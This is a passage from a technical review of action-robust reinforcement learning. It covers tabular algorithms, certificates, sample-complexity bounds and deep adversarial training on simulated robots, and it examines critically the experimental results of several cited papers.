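Tessler and colleagues note that the two players can swap roles without losing the convergence guarantee. The program then solves fully for the adversary and updates the agent greedily. The value it reports is now the robust value of the agent's current policy, which rises towards the optimum, here from 4.74 to 6.14. This order is safer if the computation may have to stop early.

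### The soft version and the Frank-Wolfe step

Soft PR-PI changes only the adversary's update. Instead of switching completely to the most harmful actions, the adversary moves a fraction η of the way:

new adversary policy = (1 − η) × old policy + η × most harmful policy

This is a Frank-Wolfe step, a standard way to minimise a function over a convex set. It uses the gradient to form a linear approximation of the function, finds the valid policy that minimises this approximation, and moves the current policy part of the way towards it. The result is a mixture of two valid policies, so its probabilities are always valid, whereas an ordinary gradient step could produce invalid ones, such as −0.1 for one action and 1.1 for another.

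In a PR-MDP, the policy at the end of that line is PR-PI's greedy policy. The gradient with respect to the adversary's probability of action b in state s is q(s, b) times a weight for how often the run visits s. The weight is the same for every action in s, so it doesn't affect which action has the lowest value. With η = 1, the soft algorithm is therefore identical to PR-PI.

The convergence result, Theorem 3 in Tessler and colleagues' paper, follows from comparing one round with one backup. If v_k is the value after round k, the next value satisfies

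v* ≤ v_{k+1} ≤ (1 − η) v_k + η T v_k

where T is the PR-MDP backup. The backup shrinks the error by at least the factor γ, and the rest of the mixture leaves it unchanged. The largest error therefore shrinks each round by at least the factor

1 − η + γη

When γ = 0.99, each round multiplies the error bound by 0.99 if η = 1, so halving the bound takes about 69 rounds. If η = 0.1, the factor is 0.999 and halving takes about 693 rounds.

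Actual progress can be much faster than the guarantee. For the walking robot with γ = 0.9 and η = 0.1, the factor is 0.99, so the error is again guaranteed to halve only within 69 rounds. The value falls from 10 to 9.24 and then 8.81 in the first two rounds, and the error halves in five. Coming within 0.01 of the answer takes 53 rounds, whereas PR-PI reached the answer in one update of the adversary.

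Real computations contain errors, so slower convergence can be worth accepting because a small step limits the harm from a wrong estimate of the most damaging action. Tessler and colleagues expect this advantage by analogy with conservative policy iteration, a single-agent method, but do not prove it. They point out that a small change in the adversary can cause a large change in the agent. For example, the walking robot's best reply switches from shuffling to striding when the adversary dives on about 6% of its turns.

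### Why the NR-MDP needs a harder step

In the NR-MDP, the agent's step is still an ordinary MDP. The adversary's step is harder, because the agent's best action depends on what the adversary does. In each state the adversary must find the distribution ν that solves

min over ν of max over μ of E[ q(s, (1 − α) a + α b) ]

with a drawn from μ and b from ν. (The printed algorithm omits γ here and labels the result as the agent's policy instead of the adversary's.) For a motor with 21 torque levels, this means solving a linear program over a table of 441 entries for every state in every round. With that step, the error again shrinks by the factor γ.

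Without it, the algorithm can cycle forever, as in the earlier example with a squared reward. Suppose α = 0.2 and the adversary picks the most harmful reply to the agent's current action, as in PR-PI. If the agent picks 1, the adversary picks −1. The agent then switches to −1, the adversary switches to 1, and the cycle repeats. At γ = 0.9, the algorithm computes a value of 10 every round, although the true value is 6.4.

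Smaller steps don't fix this. With η = 0.1, the adversary's policy settles into a nearly even mixture of −1 and 1, and the reported value stays around 7.0. An exactly even mixture would still give 6.8. The adversary's best policy is to pick 0, but 0 is not the most harmful response to either of the agent's actions, so the greedy update never selects it.

The min-max step finds it immediately, and the reported value is then 6.4. However, a best reply to the adversary's policy may not guarantee this value to the agent. If the adversary picks 0, always picking 1 is a best reply, but it guarantees only 3.6. To guarantee 6.4, the program must also solve the one-step game from the agent's side and keep the resulting randomised policy.

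If the adversary sees the agent's action, no linear program is needed. For each of the 21 commands, the code finds the worst of the 21 disturbances, then chooses the command with the best worst case. Tessler and colleagues used neither a linear program nor this search in their neural-network experiments. They applied Soft PR-PI to both models and called it a heuristic for the NR-MDP.

### Learning without a model or an attack

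If the transition probabilities are unknown, the agent has to learn from experience. Ordinary Q-learning keeps a table of Q-values and, after each move, shifts one entry towards the reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. Klima and colleagues change only that target. In this report's notation it becomes

r + γ [ (1 − α) maxₐ Q(s′, a) + α min_b Q(s′, b) ]

Suppose a move costs 1, the best action in the next cell has a Q-value of −12, the worst has −112, α is 0.1 and there is no discounting. The Q-learning target is −1 − 12 = −13. The target in the robust version, Q(κ) in Klima et al., is −1 + 0.9(−12) + 0.1(−112) = −23, so the agent learns to avoid that cell even if no slip has happened there.

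The adversary never has to act, which matters when training on a real machine. But the agent must have tried the harmful action or have a realistic starting estimate for it. If every entry in the table starts at zero and all rewards are negative, an untried step off a cliff looks like the best action in its cell, so it doesn't affect the minimum.

Klima and colleagues prove that the table converges to the optimal robust Q-values for any fixed α. The proof requires finitely many states and actions, bounded rewards, infinitely many visits to every state-action pair, and step sizes that shrink at a suitable rate. If α decays to zero, the method converges to the ordinary optimum. They also give a version of Expected SARSA, which replaces the maximum with the average over the agent's exploratory policy. They prove that this version converges for a fixed exploration rate but leave open the case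 of a declining rate.

In the grid worlds, the robust methods led most clearly over the first 100 episodes, especially when attacks occurred during training. Over 100,000 episodes, they still outperformed Q-learning and SARSA but sometimes only matched Expected SARSA.

### Learning with certificates

A designer cannot tell how good the current policy is just from knowing that an algorithm converges in the limit. Liu and colleagues address this with Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Certificates (ARRLC), an algorithm for tasks that restart after H steps, with S states, A actions and a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. ARRLC keeps an optimistic estimate of every Q-value, which starts at the largest possible return, and a pessimistic one, which starts at zero.

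During an episode, the agent chooses the action with the highest optimistic estimate. The simulated adversary chooses the action with the lowest pessimistic estimate, which the program executes with probability α. Both rules encourage exploration because an untried action has a very high optimistic estimate and a very low pessimistic one.

After the episode, the program updates its estimates of the rewards and transitions and plans backwards from the last step. It adds a margin to each optimistic estimate and subtracts the same margin from each pessimistic one. The margin is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of times the program has tried the action. The value of a state is then (1 − α) times the estimate for the agent's action plus α times the estimate for the adversary's.

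With high probability, these values satisfy

optimistic value ≥ best possible robust value ≥ robust value of the agent's policy ≥ pessimistic value

The first inequality holds even if the program picks the wrong adversary, because a less harmful action can only raise the optimistic value. The last inequality holds because the pessimistic value is computed against an adversary at least as damaging as the real one. The two outer numbers form the policy's certificate. If they are 70 and 62 in a 100-step task, the policy earns at least 62 on average against the worst adversary of strength α, and no policy can guarantee more than 70. The program returns the policy with the narrowest interval found so far.

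A certificate applies only to the training environment, so it does not protect against errors in the simulator. Unlike Q(κ), ARRLC executes the harmful actions. At α = 0.2 it does so on a fifth of all steps, which is acceptable in simulation but rarely on a real robot.

### How many episodes learning takes

Let ε stand here for accuracy, the largest acceptable gap between the policy's robust value and the best possible one. Leaving out constants and logarithms, ARRLC needs at most about

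SAH³/ε² + S²AH³/ε

episodes. The first term dominates when ε is small, and it matches a known lower bound for ordinary MDPs. Since an ordinary MDP is a PR-MDP with α = 0, no algorithm that works for every α can improve on that order. Liu and colleagues call ARRLC optimal up to logarithmic factors for this reason. The argument does not show that the bound is tight at each α, however. At α = 1 every policy is equally good and the agent has nothing to learn.

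General algorithms for two-player games also solve the problem, but Liu and colleagues calculate that these algorithms have bounds larger than ARRLC's by a factor of A or H². ARRLC avoids the factor of A because the PR-MDP backup can be computed without considering pairs of actions.

In a task the size of the paper's Cliff Walking test, with 48 cells, four actions and 100 steps, the first term is 192 million episodes for ε = 1 and the second is 9.2 billion. The first term is larger only when ε is below 1/S, or about 0.02 on a return of up to 100. (The paper gives the condition as H/S, which does not match the two terms in its theorem.) These numbers are useful for comparing how algorithms scale, but they greatly overstate how many episodes an easy grid requires.

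ARRLC also has to store a count for each possible transition at each step, up to 921,600 in this example. Liu and colleagues' model-free alternative, AR-UCBH, stores only tables of Q-estimates and visit counts, each with 19,200 entries. It updates only the state-action pairs it visits, and changes its policy in a state only if the pessimistic value improves. However, its bound is of order SAH⁵/ε², with a leading term 10,000 times as large as ARRLC's when H is 100.

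In the 2024 journal version, Liu and colleagues conclude that action-robust learning faces the same sample-complexity barriers as standard reinforcement learning. ARRLC's bound holds for every α, but other robust models do not always achieve robustness with so few samples. *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (2026) also obtains a bound of the same order as for ordinary MDPs, but only when, among other conditions, the radius of the KL ball is below (1 − γ)², which is 0.0001 at γ = 0.99.

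Guarantees for continuous states are much weaker. *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees* (Ganguly, Pandit and Ghosh, 2026) studies systems in which the next state is a smooth function of the agent's and the adversary's actions, plus noise. An NR-MDP can take this form, but a PR-MDP generally cannot because its next state jumps between two outcomes. The agent must also satisfy a safety constraint, and the worst adversary for the reward may not be the worst for safety.

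The algorithm learns a model of the system and plans with the most favourable version that fits the data. Its average shortfall per episode, in both reward and safety, provably tends to zero. But the bound on the reward shortfall contains a constant C, at least 1, raised to the power H. With C = 1.5 and H = 100, that factor alone is about 4 × 10¹⁷. The guarantee is also relative only to deterministic policies, so the target in the squared-reward example is 0.36 per step instead of 0.64.

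### Tests of the tabular methods

Liu and colleagues tested ARRLC on a 4 × 12 Cliff Walking grid and on Inverted Pendulum, where the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright. They trained it with α = 0.2 in an undisturbed simulator, where the only slips came from the algorithm itself. In testing, another action replaced the agent's with some probability. The replacement was either random or a fixed adversarial action, which was a step towards the cliff in Cliff Walking and a push of 0.5 newtons to the left in Inverted Pendulum. They averaged the return over 100 runs.

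ARRLC earned much more overall than ORLC, the non-robust algorithm it is based on. ORLC also uses optimistic estimates and certificates, so the comparison isolates the effect of planning for an adversary fairly well. The hostile tests are milder than the worst case, though, because an adversary that always pushes left will sometimes help a falling pole. The adversary in the certificate would choose its direction according to the pole's lean.

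ARRLC also converged in fewer episodes than Q(κ), Klima and colleagues' method. Part of that lead probably comes from planning rather than robustness, because ARRLC learns a model and replans every state after each episode, while Q(κ) updates one table entry per move. Replanning was fast enough to be practical on these problems, with 100 training episodes taking about 5 seconds for Cliff Walking and 22 seconds for the pendulum on one processor core.

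### Planning with the wrong slip probability

Tree search plans from the current state instead of filling in a complete table. The planner simulates many futures, concentrates on the promising ones, and picks the first move that leads to the best results. In *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning*, Dam, Panaganti and colleagues (2025) adapted this method to plan for the worst case. Their planner estimates the transition probabilities from its simulations and, at each point in the tree, assumes the worst distribution within a set distance of the estimate. They prove that the error in the value of the current state shrinks inversely with the square root of the number of simulations, the same rate as without robustness.

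One test of robust planning uses Frozen Lake, a grid with hazards where moves sometimes fail because the agent slips. The slips are random and the uncertainty set is a ball around the transition law, so this is not a PR-MDP, but the test shows what happens when a planner assumes the wrong slip rate. The table gives the percentage of runs that reached the goal. All the robust planners used a ball of radius 0.5.

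| Slip rate in planning | Planner | Actual rate 0.1 | Actual rate 0.3 | Actual rate 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Standard | 15 | 10 | 7 |
| 0.3 | Total variation | 18 | 12 | 8 |
| 0.3 | Chi-squared | 55 | 35 | 18 |
| 0.3 | Wasserstein | 58 | 32 | 20 |
| 0.5 | Standard | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 0.5 | Total variation | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| 0.5 | Chi-squared | 25 | 15 | 8 |
| 0.5 | Wasserstein | 28 | 18 | 10 |

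Two of the robust planners did far better than the standard one, even when the assumed slip rate was correct. At a rate of 0.3, they scored 35% and 32%, against 10% for the standard planner. Protection against a wrong model therefore cannot fully explain their advantage. Dam and colleagues suggest that caution makes decisions more reliable even when the model is right. But with the right model and enough simulations, a standard planner should find a plan about as good as any, so this one had evidently not searched enough.

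The bottom-right entries support the same conclusion. When the actual slip rate was 0.5, every planner did better by assuming 0.3 than by assuming the correct rate. The Wasserstein planner, for example, succeeded in 20% of runs instead of 10%. The experiment is therefore better evidence about planning with limited search than about how to choose a slip rate.

The PR-MDP backup would fit into the same kind of tree and take less computation. Finding the worst distribution in a ball takes on the order of S log S operations, while the PR-MDP backup needs only the lowest of the action values already stored at each point. However, tree search runs few simulations of bad actions, so its estimate of the lowest value would be poor. A planner for the PR-MDP would also have to explore to find the adversary's best actions, as ARRLC does.

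## Training neural networks against an action adversary

A walking robot's joint angles and torques vary continuously, so no table can list them. Tessler and colleagues replaced the tables with neural networks in Action-Robust DDPG (AR-DDPG), which extends DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), a 2015 actor-critic method whose actor outputs a single action for each state. AR-DDPG adds an adversary, a network like the actor that learns to output harmful actions. The actor and adversary share one critic, which estimates the return from executing a given action now and letting both networks choose all later actions, each with its share of control.

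At every time step, the program does the following:

1. It computes the actor's action and the adversary's. In a PR-MDP it picks the adversary's with probability α and the actor's otherwise, and in an NR-MDP it blends them. It adds any exploration noise and executes the result.
2. It stores the state, the executed action, the reward and the next state in a replay buffer, a memory of past steps.
3. It updates the actor and the critic N times, each time on a random batch from the buffer.
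4. It updates the adversary once.
5. It moves the target networks, which are slowly changing copies of all three networks, slightly towards the current ones.

The critic learns by moving its estimates towards a target that the program computes with the slow copies. If f(s) is the actor's action and f̄(s) the adversary's, the targets are

PR-MDP: r + γ [ (1 − α) Q(s′, f(s′)) + α Q(s′, f̄(s′)) ]

NR-MDP: r + γ Q(s′, (1 − α) f(s′) + α f̄(s′))

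The PR-MDP target has the same form as the target in Q(κ), the tabular method of Klima and colleagues. Here the two networks supply the best and worst actions, because a program cannot compare infinitely many torques to find them.

The loop approximates Soft PR-PI. It uses N actor updates in place of fully solving the agent's MDP, and a single adversary update in place of a small change in the adversary's policy.

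### The two gradients

Proposition 5 in Tessler and colleagues' paper gives the direction in which to change the actor's weights θ and the adversary's weights θ̄. If J is the expected return of the two players' joint behaviour, then

∇_θ J = (1 − α) E[ ∇_θ f(s) ∇ₐ Q(s, a) ]

∇_θ̄ J = α E[ ∇_θ̄ f̄(s) ∇ₐ Q(s, ā) ]

The averages run over the states that the two players visit together. The first factor in each average describes how the action changes with the weights, and the second describes how the return changes with the action. The program moves the actor's weights along their gradient to raise the return, and moves the adversary's weights against their gradient to lower it.

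The two models evaluate the slope of the critic at different actions. In the PR-MDP, a is the actor's own action and ā is the adversary's, while in the NR-MDP both are the blended action. The table gives an example with α = 0.1, in which the actor outputs 0.5 and the adversary outputs −1 in every state.

| | PR-MDP | NR-MDP |
|---|---|---|
| Executed action, before noise | 0.5 (90% of steps) or −1 (10%) | 0.35 |
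| Value of the next state in the target | 0.9 Q(s′, 0.5) + 0.1 Q(s′, −1) | Q(s′, 0.35) |
| Slope that updates the actor | at 0.5 | at 0.35 |
| Slope that updates the adversary | at −1 | at 0.35 |

For the PR-MDP, the proof starts from the value of a state, (1 − α) Q(s, f(s)) + α Q(s, f̄(s)). Changing the actor's weights changes f(s) but not f̄(s), so only the first term changes directly. Both terms also change through later states, where the same argument applies. Adding up these effects gives the average over visited states. The adversary's current action does not appear in the actor's gradient, just as it drops out of the agent's choice in the tabular backup.

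In the NR-MDP both players use the same slope, which can stall training. For example, the drone that should hold still has a reward of minus the square of the executed action. If α is 0.1 and the adversary outputs 1, the actor learns to output about −0.11, which cancels the push and makes the executed action zero. The slope is also zero there, so neither network changes further. But the adversary could lower the reward to about −0.04 by switching to −1, whereas if the actor output 0, the reward would never fall below −0.01. The actor has learned to cancel one adversary instead of preparing for the worst one. In the PR-MDP the same actor would learn to output 0 whatever the adversary did.

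### What the theory no longer guarantees

The convergence proof for Soft PR-PI assumes a finite number of states, exact values and an agent that finds its best reply in every round. AR-DDPG meets none of these conditions, so the proof does not apply to it in either the PR-MDP or the NR-MDP, and training may cycle or settle on a poor policy. Tessler and colleagues therefore call the method a heuristic.

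Soft PR-PI has no proof for the NR-MDP, even with exact tables. The NR-MDP's optimal policy may also be randomised, which a deterministic actor cannot represent.

The return against the trained adversary is not the robust value, because a stronger adversary could push the return lower. Training the adversary by following the critic's gradient leads to a local minimum, which may not be the lowest one, and the critic itself contains errors.

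### The Hopper study

Tessler and colleagues tuned AR-DDPG on Hopper, a one-legged body in the physics simulator MuJoCo. Their experiments date from 2019, and the results are now mainly of historical interest. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) collects 17 robust learning algorithms in one library, and none of the robust methods in its comparison table is designed to handle changed actions.

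The Hopper study varied three settings:

- α was 0.01, 0.05, 0.1, 0.15 or 0.2.
- N, the number of actor updates per adversary update, was 2, 5, 10 or 20.
- Exploration used no noise, Ornstein–Uhlenbeck noise (random errors in the action that persist from one step to the next) or parameter-space noise (random changes to the networks' weights).

The team trained each configuration with five random seeds. They ran each final policy for 100 episodes without an adversary, on bodies with masses not used in training. The baseline was DDPG with parameter-space noise, the best version of DDPG in their experiments.

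The PR-MDP did best with α between 0.1 and 0.15. The NR-MDP often did about as well, but its results followed no clear pattern, and slight changes in the settings could alter them radically. The stalling in the drone example may be part of the reason, since what the actor learns there depends on where the adversary happens to be.

The theory does not explain the PR-MDP's success with new masses. Like the heavier cart, a heavier hopper is outside the PR-MDP's uncertainty set for every α below 1, so a good robust value does not guarantee good performance on it. The NR-MDP covers moderate increases in mass, at least for a simple cart, but it was less predictable than the PR-MDP. Chen and colleagues similarly found, across 273 test conditions, that the kind of change a method was designed for did not reliably predict where it would do well.

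The best α for Hopper is therefore a training setting that happened to produce policies that coped with new masses, not an estimate of how often an actuator slips. A designer with a log from a real actuator has no reason to copy it.

### Results on other bodies

For the remaining MuJoCo tasks, the team kept each model's settings fixed. The PR-MDP used parameter-space noise, α = 0.1 and ten actor updates per adversary update. Ornstein–Uhlenbeck noise had done better in some Hopper configurations, but parameter-space noise was more stable, and α = 0.1 was at the more cautious end of the range that worked well. The NR-MDP used Ornstein–Uhlenbeck noise, α = 0.1 and one actor update per adversary update, a ratio not listed among the Hopper study's values.

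The tests changed the body's mass or replaced the chosen action with a random one at various rates. On most tasks both models beat DDPG without further tuning. The PR-MDP did better than the NR-MDP on Hopper, but not on every task.

These tests are milder than the problem defined by the models. Random replacements are often harmless, as they were for the delivery robot, and no test trained a new adversary against the finished policy. The results are evidence that the policies tolerated random slips and new masses, but they do not measure worst-case performance.

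### Better returns without any disturbance

Surprisingly, both models usually beat DDPG even when nothing disturbed the robot. In theory, a robust policy can at best match the optimal policy in undisturbed conditions, and it often does worse. DDPG must therefore have failed to find the optimal policy, and training with an adversary must have helped the learner get closer to it.

Improving exploration may be one way the adversary helps training. PR-MDP training without added noise beat DDPG with its best noise. An adversary that takes over on 10% of steps often puts the robot in awkward states and fills the replay buffer with actions the actor would not select. The critic then learns what these actions lead to, and the actor is trained to recover from them.

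To separate the effects of exploration and the robust objective, Tessler and colleagues ran an off-policy test in which the actor alone collected the data but the updates still assumed an adversary. The NR-MDP kept most of its advantage, and executing the adversary's actions during data collection made training only slightly more stable. The PR-MDP needed both the robust updates and the adversary's actions.

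A likely reason is the distance between the actions in the data and those in the critic's target. On a scale from −1 to 1 with α = 0.1, the blended action in an NR-MDP is never more than 0.2 from the actor's command, so the data probably contain similar actions. In a PR-MDP, the target includes the adversary's own action, which can be anywhere in the range. If such actions are never executed, the critic has to extrapolate their values. Q(κ) has the same weakness.

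If the result holds on other tasks, an engineer could train a real machine for the NR-MDP without an adversary altering its actions during training. PR-MDP training would require deliberately bad actions on about a tenth of all steps.

### A stronger adversary made the results worse

AR-DDPG normally updates the actor at least as often as the adversary. A variant reversed this, with N adversary updates for each actor update. In the PR-MDP, max-min equals min-max even for deterministic policies, so the reversal should not change the final value. In the NR-MDP, it could in theory give a worse result. In practice, the stronger adversary reduced performance, which contradicts the prediction for the PR-MDP.

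Tessler and colleagues suggest two reasons. Training lasted equally long in both versions, so the actor received fewer updates when the adversary received more. A fast-learning adversary may also drive the actor early on into a poor policy that small gradient steps cannot escape. The test does not show which explanation is right. It also does not refute the theory, which is about optimal policies rather than partly trained networks. A fairer test would give the actor the same number of updates in both versions.

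### The Inverted Pendulum failure

On Inverted Pendulum, the PR-MDP policies did worse than plain DDPG. Tessler and colleagues suggest that settings tuned on Hopper may not suit the pendulum, or that an adversary with α = 0.1 may be too strong for any agent to learn the task.

Later work makes it less likely that the adversary was simply too strong. Liu and colleagues' tabular algorithm, ARRLC, learned a useful policy for a version of the pendulum at α = 0.2. Kamalaruban and colleagues trained NR-MDP policies at α = 0.1 by adding random noise to the weight updates, and these policies did better on the pendulum than those trained with the 2019 method. They tuned the exploration noise for each method and task, so badly chosen noise probably doesn't explain the whole failure either.

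In *Taming the Adversary*, Lee and Lee (2026) repeated the comparison with 20 seeds and α = 0.1. They measured a cost that grows as the pole tilts and the cart drifts, so lower is better. The table gives average costs without disturbances, under a constant sideways push on the pole (6 in the simulator's units), and with the hardest combination of pole and cart masses.

| Training method | No disturbance | Constant push | Most difficult masses |
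|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG | 0.61 | 28.76 | 19.40 |
| RARL | 0.59 | 28.48 | 21.85 |
| PR-MDP | 4.24 | 43.33 | 20.28 |
| NR-MDP | 8.17 | 34.66 | 28.73 |

Both action-robust methods did worse than DDPG in every column. RARL, whose adversary pushes the pole directly, did about as well as DDPG when there was no disturbance, so training against an adversary does not by itself ruin performance on this task. However, Lee and Lee used the same α on both of their tasks, so it is unclear whether a smaller α would have helped.

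On a harder task with two linked poles, changing the masses hardly affected the PR-MDP's cost. When the upper pole had twice its normal mass and the lower one had half, the PR-MDP's cost was 1.65, the lowest of the six methods in the main comparison, while Lee and Lee's method had a cost of 6.17. The PR-MDP can therefore still help with changes in mass on some bodies, as it did on Hopper.

### Does action robustness act as regularisation?

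Tessler and colleagues concluded that action robustness can act as implicit regularisation, because robust training improved returns even without disturbances. Regularisation steers training towards simpler or smoother solutions, which tend to work better in conditions the learner has not met. Earlier research had connected robustness with regularisation in support vector machines, a kind of classifier, and the team expected a similar but more complex connection in reinforcement learning.

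The NR-MDP plausibly helps by steering the actor away from errors in the critic. A critic network can have narrow false peaks, where it overestimates the value of actions, and an ordinary actor learns to choose those actions. An adversary that shifts every action a little makes narrow peaks less attractive than broad ones, where a small shift barely lowers the value. The off-policy test is consistent with this explanation, because the NR-MDP kept most of its advantage when the adversary took no part in collecting data. The PR-MDP's results fit it less well. Its gains disappeared without the adversary's actions in the data, which suggests that much of its benefit came from exploration.

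The choice of DDPG as the baseline weakens the claim, because DDPG is easy to improve on. The adversary may have compensated for faults that other remedies fix with less effort. DDPG's successor, TD3, trains two critics and uses the lower estimate. It also adds a little random noise to the action in the critic's target, which smooths out narrow peaks in the estimates. When Nie and colleagues tested the two models against TD3 in 2025, the better of the two averaged 705 on the simulated body Ant without disturbances, compared with 5,548 for TD3. It also scored lower than TD3 on three other bodies.

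The small number of seeds is another weakness. Lee and Lee's own adversarial method had an average cost of 1.91 on the undisturbed pendulum, with a standard deviation of 3.92 between seeds. With five seeds, the standard error of that average would be about 1.75, almost as large as the average. Hopper may vary less, but picking the best of up to 60 configurations from five seeds each also favours configurations whose seeds happened to do well. However, the same settings worked on most of the other bodies, which luck on Hopper cannot explain, so the improvement over DDPG was probably real.

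Training a robust policy may not require an adversary. Kamalaruban and colleagues also trained a single agent on the ordinary, non-robust objective with random noise in its weight updates, and it did as well as or better than agents trained on the robust objective by standard gradient methods. *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* shows that a bonus for random behaviour, a common form of regularisation, can itself produce robust policies. In its example, a policy trained with the bonus often steers around an obstacle that the standard deterministic policy almost always hits.

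## Why adversarial training fails and the methods that repair it

When adversarial training produces a poor policy, the cause is often the training rather than the PR-MDP or NR-MDP itself. The two networks can stall at a point that is not an equilibrium, or the agent can learn to beat only one opponent. Researchers have proposed a separate repair for each failure. Some tested theirs on adversaries that change the agent's actions, and others on outside forces like those in RARL, so not every result carries over to the PR-MDP and NR-MDP.

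### Training that stalls away from the equilibrium

Kamalaruban and colleagues show how training can stall in an example with one number per player. The agent picks θ to maximise, and the adversary picks ω to minimise,

f(θ, ω) = θ²ω² − θω

with both numbers between −2 and 2. The equilibrium is θ = ω = 0, where f is 0. However, both players' slopes are also zero wherever θω = 0.5, and there f is −0.25.

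Suppose both players start at 1 and follow their slopes in very small steps. θ rises to about 1.37 and ω falls to about 0.37. Their product is then 0.5, so both stop. The agent could earn 1.27 against this adversary by switching to −2, or guarantee 0 against any adversary by picking 0, but neither choice is a small step away. A small step raises f slightly, but the adversary's slope is steeper here, so the adversary cancels the gain before the agent can take another step.

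The paper proves that every start with θω above 0.5 ends on this curve. It adds that other starts can reach the equilibrium, but its proof shows that θ² + ω² stays constant when the steps are very small. Players who start less than 1 away from the equilibrium therefore circle it forever, and those who start further away end up on the curve.

The remedy, MixedNE-LD, adds random noise to every update of both players' weights, a technique known as Langevin dynamics. It also trains each network for several steps against a frozen copy of the other and averages the results. In theory, the method searches for a probability distribution over networks for each player, but in practice it returns a single averaged network for each.

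With step size η, two noisy steps from a point on the curve change the average product from 0.5 to

0.5 − 4η² [ η(θ² + ω²) + 14η² ]

For the stalled players above and η = 0.1, this is 0.486, so on average the noise moves the players off the curve. The product shrinks, but the average of θ² + ω² rises from 2 to at least 2.8 because the noise also scatters the players. The theorem therefore explains how the method leaves the curve but not how it reaches the equilibrium, although the team describes the change as a move towards the equilibrium. In simulations of the example with much weaker noise, MixedNE-LD escaped the curve, while the standard methods stayed on it.

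The main experiments used the NR-MDP with α = 0.1 on eight simulated control tasks, from Inverted Pendulum to Humanoid. Each method trained for 500,000 steps with five seeds, and the trained policies then ran with new masses and frictions. MixedNE-LD did better than both AR-DDPG, which uses plain gradient updates, and Extra-Adam, which looks one step ahead before each update. It also learned Inverted Pendulum, on which AR-DDPG had failed.

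The size of this lead is uncertain because the tuning was uneven. For each body, the team chose the best of 24 noise settings for MixedNE-LD but the best of only six for each competing method. With five seeds, choosing from more settings makes it more likely that the best result was partly luck.

A smaller test used a point that moves along a line and slips at random on 20% of its moves. The team tested the trained policies at slip rates from 0 to 40%. Noisy training again did best, with or without an adversary.

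### Overfitting to one opponent

An agent that does well against the adversary it trained with can do badly against any other. Vinitsky and colleagues give the example of a robot walking east while an adversary blows wind from the north or the south. A deterministic adversary always blows from the same side in a given state, so the robot learns to lean into the wind and may become unstable when the wind stops.

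The drone that learned to cancel a constant push had the same problem. Suppose it instead meets two adversaries with α = 0.1, one that outputs 1 and one that outputs −1, and cannot tell which it is facing. Its average cost for a command a is now

½ (0.9a + 0.1)² + ½ (0.9a − 0.1)² = 0.81a² + 0.01

The best command is 0, which is also best against the worst adversary, but this works only if the adversaries differ. If three adversaries each pick a side at random, they all pick the same side a quarter of the time.

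Vinitsky's team trained agents against one, three or five adversaries, with one drawn at random for each run. Each adversary added its action to the agent's and learned only from its own runs. The adversaries differed only because of their random starting weights and the randomness of training. The team used PPO, a standard method for training randomised policies.

The team then swapped adversaries between training runs. Agents trained against a single adversary scored well against their own and very badly against the others, while agents trained against three scored about equally well against all of them. The return measured at the end of single-adversary training can therefore be far above the policy's robust value.

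The trained policies were also tested on eight new combinations of friction per body. The table gives average returns over ten seeds. It includes domain randomisation, which varies physical parameters randomly during training (here mass and friction) instead of using an adversary.

| Body | No adversary | One | Three | Five | Domain randomisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 472 | 913 | 1,598 | 1,565 | 1,636 |
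| Half-cheetah | 5,592 | 5,664 | 6,046 | 6,406 | 3,656 |
| Ant | 2,908 | 3,206 | 3,272 | 3,203 | 3,613 |

The extra adversaries made a large difference only on Hopper, in five of its eight tests, where training against three adversaries raised the return from about 420 to about 2,200. In the other three tests, agents trained this way scored about 600, hardly more than the 560 of an agent trained with no adversary, while domain randomisation scored about 1,680. Such gaps are to be expected, because an adversary that acts through the motors cannot change the friction of a foot.

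Domain randomisation also has a weakness. On half-cheetah, the policy learned to do well on slippery surfaces by sacrificing performance on other surfaces. When the team changed the training range for friction from 0.1–0.9 to 0.5–1.5, domain randomisation gave the most robust policy.

On Hopper, adding adversaries stopped helping after three. The total amount of training data stayed the same, so each adversary had less to learn from, which may explain the decline.

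### An adversary of the wrong strength

AR-DDPG keeps α fixed throughout training, so an untrained policy faces the same adversary strength as a trained one. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Adversarial Perturbations in Action Space* (Liu, Kuang and Wang, 2024) compared two fixed strengths in the NR-MDP. At α = 0.2, returns without disturbance fell sharply on Hopper and half-cheetah, but most policies performed better when tested with new masses. At α = 0.01, returns without disturbance held up, but the policies gained less robustness.

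Their method, A2P-SAC, starts at α = 0.1 and adjusts it at every step. It builds on soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard method that rewards a policy for choosing its actions more randomly. If d is the distance between the agent's action and the adversary's, and D is the running average of that distance, then

new α = old α + c × sign(D − d) × σ(|D − d|)

where c is a learning rate and σ is presumably the logistic function, which is always positive. The strength rises when the two actions are closer than usual and falls when they are further apart. (The accompanying text describes the reverse, a weaker attack when the actions are close.) The distortion in an NR-MDP is α times the distance between the actions, so the printed rule keeps the distortion at a steadier size. It takes no account of how well the agent is doing.

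In tests with five seeds, A2P-SAC came close to plain SAC's return during training on most of the four bodies. It did better than SAC and fixed-strength training over 121 combinations of mass and friction. It also did better than a version that drew α at random.

A further test on Hopper casts doubt on whether the rule is the reason. Liu, Kuang and Wang varied β, the weight that the running average gives to the past. At β = 1 the average stays at its starting value of zero, so under the printed rule α can only fall and the adversary's influence fades away. This setting had the second-highest returns of the six tried, with 2,972 undisturbed and 2,566 with disturbed observations, compared with 3,043 and 2,621 for the best. With standard deviations of roughly 500 and 800, the two settings are indistinguishable.

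A2P-SAC is also awkward for a designer who has chosen α to cover a measured fault, because it moves α away from its starting value.

Reddi, Tölle and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula*, leave the adversary's strength alone and change how well it plays. In their method, QARL, the adversary picks action b with a probability proportional to

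exp( −Q(s, b) / τ )

where τ is called the temperature. Suppose one push would leave the agent with a return of 10 and another with 4. The adversary picks the more harmful push 52% of the time at τ = 60, 73% at τ = 6 and 95% at τ = 2.

QARL starts with a high temperature, at which the adversary acts almost at random, and lowers it as the agent improves. More precisely, it draws temperatures from a probability distribution and shifts that distribution towards zero after each round. It limits the size of each shift and requires the agent's expected return to stay above a set threshold.

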